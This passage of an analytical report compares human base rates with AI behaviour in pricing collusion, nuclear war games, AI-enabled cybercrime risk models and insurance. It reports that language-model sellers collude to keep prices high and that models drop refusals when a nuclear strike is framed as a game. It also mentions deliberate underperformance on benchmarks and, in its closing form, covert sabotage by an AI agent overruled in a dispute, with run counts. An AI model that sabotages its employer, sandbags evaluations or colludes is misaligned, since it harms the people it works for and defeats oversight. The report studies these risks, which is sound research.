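Fish and colleagues report that prices also stayed high when the two sellers used different pricing agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues found that some differences between sellers matter a lot in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). They used a small DeepSeek model in a similar market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition. They instructed the "patient" sellers to value future profits.

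| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model and one that values only current profit | 10% |
| Two patient models, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient model and one self-learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
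| Five patient models | 3% |

The five sellers never settled on similar prices, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that having more sellers breaks up collusion, as it does among people.

The last three rows understate the price increases because every percentage is measured against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls with more sellers, and the experiment's demand formula implies about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Collusion still weakens beyond three sellers, but four models kept prices well above the competitive level, which four people usually fail to do. This contrast is only suggestive because no people took part in this market.

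### The same market for people and models

Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, put both in one market. They analyzed the choices of 966 people who were recruited online and paired as rival sellers. Each person used a dashboard to write a pricing rule, such as "match my rival's price whenever I lose the sale", and the two rules then competed for 50 rounds. In each round, only the cheaper seller made a sale. Prices could range from 2, the competitive level, to 10. After each of the first four games, players saw the results and could change their rules for the next one.

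Three language models then did the same task with nearly the same instructions. Two of them, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, did it both with and without extended reasoning.

| Who wrote the rules | Average price |
|---|---|
| People with a plain dashboard | 3.43 |
| People who also saw a warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| People who also had a button that filled in a cooperative rule | 5.28 |
| Models, all combinations | 3.55 |
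| Models, both with extended reasoning | 5.20 |

Prices varied widely around the average over all combinations. Llama 3.3, the oldest of the models, set lower prices than people with a plain dashboard, while pairs of GLM-5 with extended reasoning set higher prices than any group of people. The claim that language models collude more than people is therefore true of only some models.

The human benchmark also depends on the tools people have. Adding a single button to the plain dashboard raised people's prices about as much as extended reasoning raised the models'. Commercial pricing tools already offer warnings and ready-made rules of this kind, so people with a plain dashboard may be the wrong comparison for the models.

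### Petrol stations and the limits of laboratory markets

Field evidence also suggests that it matters whether rivals use similar software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations in a 2024 paper. As Keppo and colleagues report, profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. The stations did not disclose what software they used, so Assad and colleagues had to infer it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Hillenbrand and colleagues found something similar when they matched rules from different groups. The cooperative button raised the average price by 1.85 when both sellers had it, but by only 0.63 when people with the button faced people without it. (The second figure comes from the first game only.)

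Laboratory markets can exaggerate the danger of collusion because they usually have few sellers, no newcomers and no manager who might notice a strange price. Two copies of the same model may also coordinate more easily than the mix of products that real companies buy. But laboratory markets can also understate the danger, because most of these experiments let sellers communicate only through prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that language models colluded more when they could send each other messages.

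The participants are another source of error. The people in the rule-writing experiment were not professional sellers, and they played for a bonus of about £3, while the models had no such incentive. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of such experiments. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that published research and court cases on collusion influence how models set prices, in which case studying collusion could make it worse.

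### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people and language models chose each of 21 possible actions in the same war game, a fictional confrontation between the US and China near Taiwan. The human players were 214 national security experts, in 48 teams that advised the US president. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated such teams in 80 games.

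GPT-3.5 chose 16 actions at frequencies that did not differ significantly from the experts'. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. But this count treats all actions as equally important, and a model could match the experts on most of them while opening fire far more often. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

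The expert teams were also more likely to stick with de-escalation. Of those that chose it in the first move, 65% turned aggressive in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the true gaps could be much smaller or larger.

Some of the differences came from how the researchers ran the models. Each model wrote out an imaginary discussion among the advisers, and longer discussions tended to produce more aggressive choices. The advisers also rarely disagreed. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or every adviser as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the choices. Real pacifists would presumably have acted differently, so a model's simulated team is a poor substitute for a human control group.

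### Nuclear crises without a human control group

Several later studies tested newer models but no people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

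*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), looks far more reassuring. Eight models, again including GPT-5.2, recommended a course of action in 76 escalation scenarios. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, although threats were much more common.

Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. A rate of 64% would require a chance of about 6% per turn. The rest of the gap could come from the deadlines, an opponent who also escalates, or the different options on offer.

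Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high "by historical standards", which compares simulated crises with real ones. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but leaders in real crises faced real consequences, and people playing Payne's game might have used nuclear weapons too. Some older evidence suggests that people would have been more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early American war games in which nuclear use rose when computer models replaced human players.

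### The objection that no one dies in a game

Nobody dies when a player launches a missile in a war game, and the human players know this. The artificial setting therefore weakens a comparison between people and models only if playing a game changes their behavior by different amounts. That could happen if experts stay cautious out of professional habit, or because colleagues are watching, while a model treats the crisis as fiction in which a dramatic ending is appropriate.

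Some models seem to stop refusing in games. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A war game may therefore overstate how willing a model would be to advise an official who asked openly. But the official could also describe a real crisis as a game, deliberately or not, and receive the advice that the refusal was meant to prevent.

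Researchers could measure the effect by varying how real the same crisis seems to both groups. If people and models still differ by about the same amount, the objection is much weaker.

### When a new model makes the result stale

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of their pricing experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level with each model.

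| Two sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% | 57% |
| Different patience | 10% | 36% |
| Unequal access to data | 7% | 42% |

Differences between the sellers reduced collusion with both models, but unequal data removed about two thirds of the price rise with the DeepSeek model and only about a quarter with GPT-5-mini. A regulator who relied on the DeepSeek result would have underestimated GPT-5-mini's price rise by a factor of six. The instructions had an even larger effect. When the researchers told two patient copies of GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, prices fell to 29% below the competitive level, almost down to cost.

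Some findings persist in newer models. Fish and colleagues first ran their market with GPT-4 around the end of 2023, and GPT-5.2 later also kept prices above the competitive level. The direction of an effect seems more likely than its size to stay the same when the model changes, but the difference between people and models can also reverse direction, as it did in the rule-writing experiment.

Before attributing a change in answers to a new model, researchers need to know how much the old model's answers vary between runs. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. Researchers who ran each model only once could easily find a difference that would disappear in a second run.

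Researchers can reuse the human results from a comparison and repeat only the AI tests. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), for example, gave six newer models the same reading material and options that university students had received in four political simulations. Researchers have good reason to repeat a comparison when there is a new model, or when an agent's instructions, its data or the number of rival agents it faces changes.

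The human results in these comparisons can also go out of date, because people increasingly make decisions with AI advice. When Hillenbrand and colleagues gave some of their human sellers a neutral chatbot adviser, 74% consulted it. The adviser had no significant effect on prices, but it ran on Llama 3.3, the model that set lower prices than people when it wrote the rules itself.

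## Building human base rates into a risk estimate

Once researchers know which parts of a human base rate carry over to AI, they can use it to estimate expected harm. This is easiest for harms that people already cause, such as cybercrime, because researchers can start from what criminals do without AI and estimate how much AI would help them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to do this in six steps:

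1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. For cybercrime, this gives 560 combinations, and the researchers keep a few that are plausible and mostly common in the past.
2. Divide each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every stage, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This baseline comes from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews it.
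4. Choose a measure of AI ability, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the experts' answers in a computer simulation, which produces a range for the yearly damage.

Human incident data matters most in the third step, which sets the baseline. The later steps adjust that baseline, so an error in it carries through to the final figure.

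### Three false estimates

Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice a bad baseline by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario and rewriting the reasons to match. They sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert and warned him that it might contain false values.

| Stage of the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
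| Running the attackers' code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The expert objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cybercrime. But the test used only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors, and Murray and colleagues do not report what he thought of the other nine estimates. A reviewer who called every figure a little high would have caught two of the three. The test also can't show that the original estimates were right, and the original reasons for all three came with a warning that the source material was weak.

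### What AI does to each number

Suppose that, without AI, attackers make four serious attempts on a company each year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the company $50 million. The expected loss is 4 × 0.05 × $50 million, or $10 million a year. If AI triples the number of attempts and doubles the success rate, the expected loss becomes 12 × 0.10 × $50 million, or $60 million a year.

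AI could double an attack's success rate without dramatically improving any one stage. If an attack has four stages and AI makes each 20% more likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes about twice as likely to succeed (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1).

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It estimated that the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage from seven of them and lowered it for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The two decreases may be an artifact of how the researchers got their estimates. AI has become much better at hacking since late 2025.

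Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the others, the researchers had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. These simulated experts sometimes assumed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the worst outcomes and lowered the average. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

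The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers partly so that experts could see where they disagree, which is harder when estimates are given only in phrases like "significant risk".

### What the multiplication hides

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the weaknesses of such models. (Malcolm Murray, the lead author of both studies above, is a co-author.) One weakness is that most models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified.

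Suppose, in the example, there is an even chance that AI changes nothing and an even chance that it multiplies attempts by five and the success rate by three. On average, attempts triple and the success rate doubles, as before, so multiplying the averages still gives $60 million. But the expected loss is $10 million in the first case and $150 million in the second, which averages $80 million. Multiplying the averages underestimates the loss because attempts and the success rate rise together.

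The expected loss also doesn't show whether failures are likely to happen together. Suppose the 12 attempts are against 12 companies with the same insurer, which has $200 million to pay claims. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the insurer has about a 0.4% chance of running out of money in a given year, because at least five would have to succeed. If all the companies rely on the same security software, and a flaw in it makes all 12 attacks succeed or all 12 fail, the chance is 10%. The expected loss is $60 million in both cases.

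Multiplying the baseline cannot account for a kind of attack that is missing from it, because any multiple of zero is zero. Researchers have to add such attacks separately. For example, a new kind of attack with a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss would add $20 million to the expected annual loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favors familiar attacks. They mention that an AI agent could attack driverless cars with a self-spreading AI program, but they thought new kinds of attack were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Within eight months, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems without any human attacker directing them. This case shows how quickly a list of scenarios can become incomplete, though it does not prove them wrong about the total damage.

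The method also depends on accurate measurements of what AI can do. If a model deliberately does badly on a benchmark, or testers don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities, every estimate that uses the benchmark will be too low.

The baseline is becoming harder to measure. Murray and Quarks's team used data from roughly the previous two or three years, before many attackers used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on crime without AI to become scarce as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, often in ways that investigators can't see. Researchers may then have to recruit people to attempt the same tasks with and without AI. Criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it.

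Because any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk, the workshop's participants thought that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can justify a precaution, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the same precaution ranks first in all of them, a government can act on that even if their estimates of the total damage differ. There may be no better check for catastrophes that haven't happened, because there are no events to compare with the predictions.

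### No baseline for loss of control

The method depends on having a record of similar incidents that didn't involve AI. Ransomware gangs would exist without AI, and their past attacks provide a starting rate. But if the scenario is that an AI system escapes its developer's control, there is no attacker without the AI. Murray and colleagues briefly acknowledge that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline. They still hope the method will work for these scenarios, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cybercrime.

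This limitation is serious because loss of control is the hazard that skeptics most often dismiss by pointing to the human record. The rate at which employees betray their employers is a poor substitute, because no benchmark score can convert it into a rate for AI.

Human data is more useful for the parts of the scenario that depend on the employer, such as how often reviewers notice a swapped file, how long it takes to cut off someone's access, and how much a ruined project costs. Companies can estimate these from experience with human insiders, then adjust the estimates for an AI agent that works faster or hides its actions better. They still need other evidence to estimate how often the agent would try.

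### Underwriting events that have never happened

Insurers sometimes have to estimate losses from events with no record. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes a scenario that a US government terrorism insurance program sent to insurers. A car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive cesium about ten kilometers downwind. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which buildings it covers in that part of Atlanta.

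Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One team writes a detailed disaster scenario, and a separate group of underwriters (people who assess risks for insurers) estimates its probability and cost. They also take account of any real incidents that occur in the meantime. The first team then publishes the scenario with the updated risk estimate and writes another scenario.

The aim is to imagine and assess events that nobody has imagined before. This counters what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues think it could also reduce excessive fear, since a vague disaster may seem less likely once someone spells out each step.

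The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, though, because insurers mainly had to estimate how much the attack would cost. Underwriters of AI scenarios would also have to estimate how likely each one is, which is much harder without past cases. Detail makes the cost easier to estimate, but a bomb at one street corner on one Tuesday is extremely unlikely, so someone must decide how many similar attacks the scenario represents. If the underwriters disagree about that, their probabilities will not be comparable.

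### How insurers handle a short claims history

Insurers face this problem with their own money, and many now exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any trained model that can create "content or responses", including text and code. S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI.

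*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by August. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), these exclusions are likely to spread quickly, but their full extent may not be clear until customers renew their policies. Some British insurers are instead adding explicit cover for AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

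Specialist insurers have begun to cover AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions. Armilla began selling AI liability insurance in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million for failures of AI agents and ties its cover to an audit. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. The paper relies on insurers' public statements, so the policies may cover less than advertised.

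*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found no public product that covers losses across many insurers' customers if one major AI provider fails. Insurance works best when claims are independent, but thousands of companies depend on the same few models. The paper proposes that insurers model this kind of shared failure and test AI agents repeatedly instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

Others are trying to price insurance policies without waiting for claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates an agent's risk from a record of its individual actions. But it tests the method with assumed failure rates in place of the claims history that insurers lack. The results can show that the method recovers the assumed losses, but not that real agents fail at those rates.

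Neither exclusions nor new policies reveal much about how dangerous AI is. An insurer may exclude a risk because it is high, because nobody can price it or because the old policy was unclear. An insurer that sells cover can limit what it pays on each claim. With a $25 million limit, it would pay an average of $30 million a year in the earlier example, and the companies would bear the other $30 million. Unlike a government, the insurer would not need to know whether the worst attack could cost $100 million or $10 billion.

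### A one-page form for the result

The form below collects the results of the earlier checks. The right-hand column is filled in for an AI agent that secretly sabotages its employer's project. Its entries draw on the espionage data and the simulated workplaces discussed at the start.

| Entry | What to write | Example: sabotage by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claim, stated so that a past case could count against it | An agent that has lost a dispute but kept its access is very unlikely to sabotage the project covertly |
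| Class | The comparison class, chosen before looking at its rate | Best: employees in the same position, whom nobody seems to have counted. Substitute: Americans who committed espionage-related offenses, 1947–2015 |
| Exposure | The number of relevant occasions | Best class: unknown. Substitute: about 207 million employee-years, assuming a constant 3 million cleared staff |
| Upper limit | The highest rate that fits the record, before and after correcting for hidden cases | From 209 known offenders: 1.1 per million employee-years, or 11 if investigators found only a tenth of offenders |
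| Constraints | What held people back, and whether it would hold the AI back | Fear of punishment: doubtful. Vetting: may not cover AI. Access controls: yes, where they exist. Conscience: varies between models |
| Optimization pressure | Whether the harmful act could earn a higher score | Sabotage would usually lower the score, but hiding a failure could raise it |
| Speed | Whether anyone could step in before the harm | One swapped file was enough, so a check has to come before the training run |
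| Scale | What could make many copies act together | Copies of a model could react alike to the same unwelcome decision |
| New capabilities | What the AI can do that people could not | Nothing new needed here, though a more capable agent might hide the act better |
| Direct tests | What the AI did in a comparable setting | Covert sabotage in 11 of 20 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 of 20 by Kimi K2.6 and none of 200 by ten other models |
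| Remaining doubt | What could make the result wrong | Researchers searched for failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro often suspected a test, and no people did the same task |
| Verdict | What the evidence supports | The human record does not establish the claim, and the tests do not give a rate for ordinary use |
| What would change it | An observation that would count for or against the claim | For: 30,000 varied, realistic runs of the model in use without covert sabotage. Against: confirmed cases in ordinary use |

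The ten models with clean records show why the verdict is so cautious. If all ten behave alike, their 200 clean runs put the upper limit at 1.5% per run, by the rule of three. If they don't, each model's limit is based on only its own 20 runs and is about 14%.

The figure of 30,000 runs comes from weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Suppose a company overrules its agents 1,000 times a year while leaving them with unchecked access, and each act of sabotage costs $2 million. The company could spend $100,000 a year to compare every file with the approved version before a run starts, which would prevent half the harm. The check pays for itself if agents sabotage the project more than once in every 10,000 times they are overruled. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the company would need about 30,000 independent runs without sabotage.

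The human record can't rule out a rate that high either. If only 1% of the employee-years in the espionage data followed a lost dispute, and all the known offenses happened in those years, the rate among employees who had lost a dispute would be about one in 10,000 per year, even before counting offenders who were never caught.
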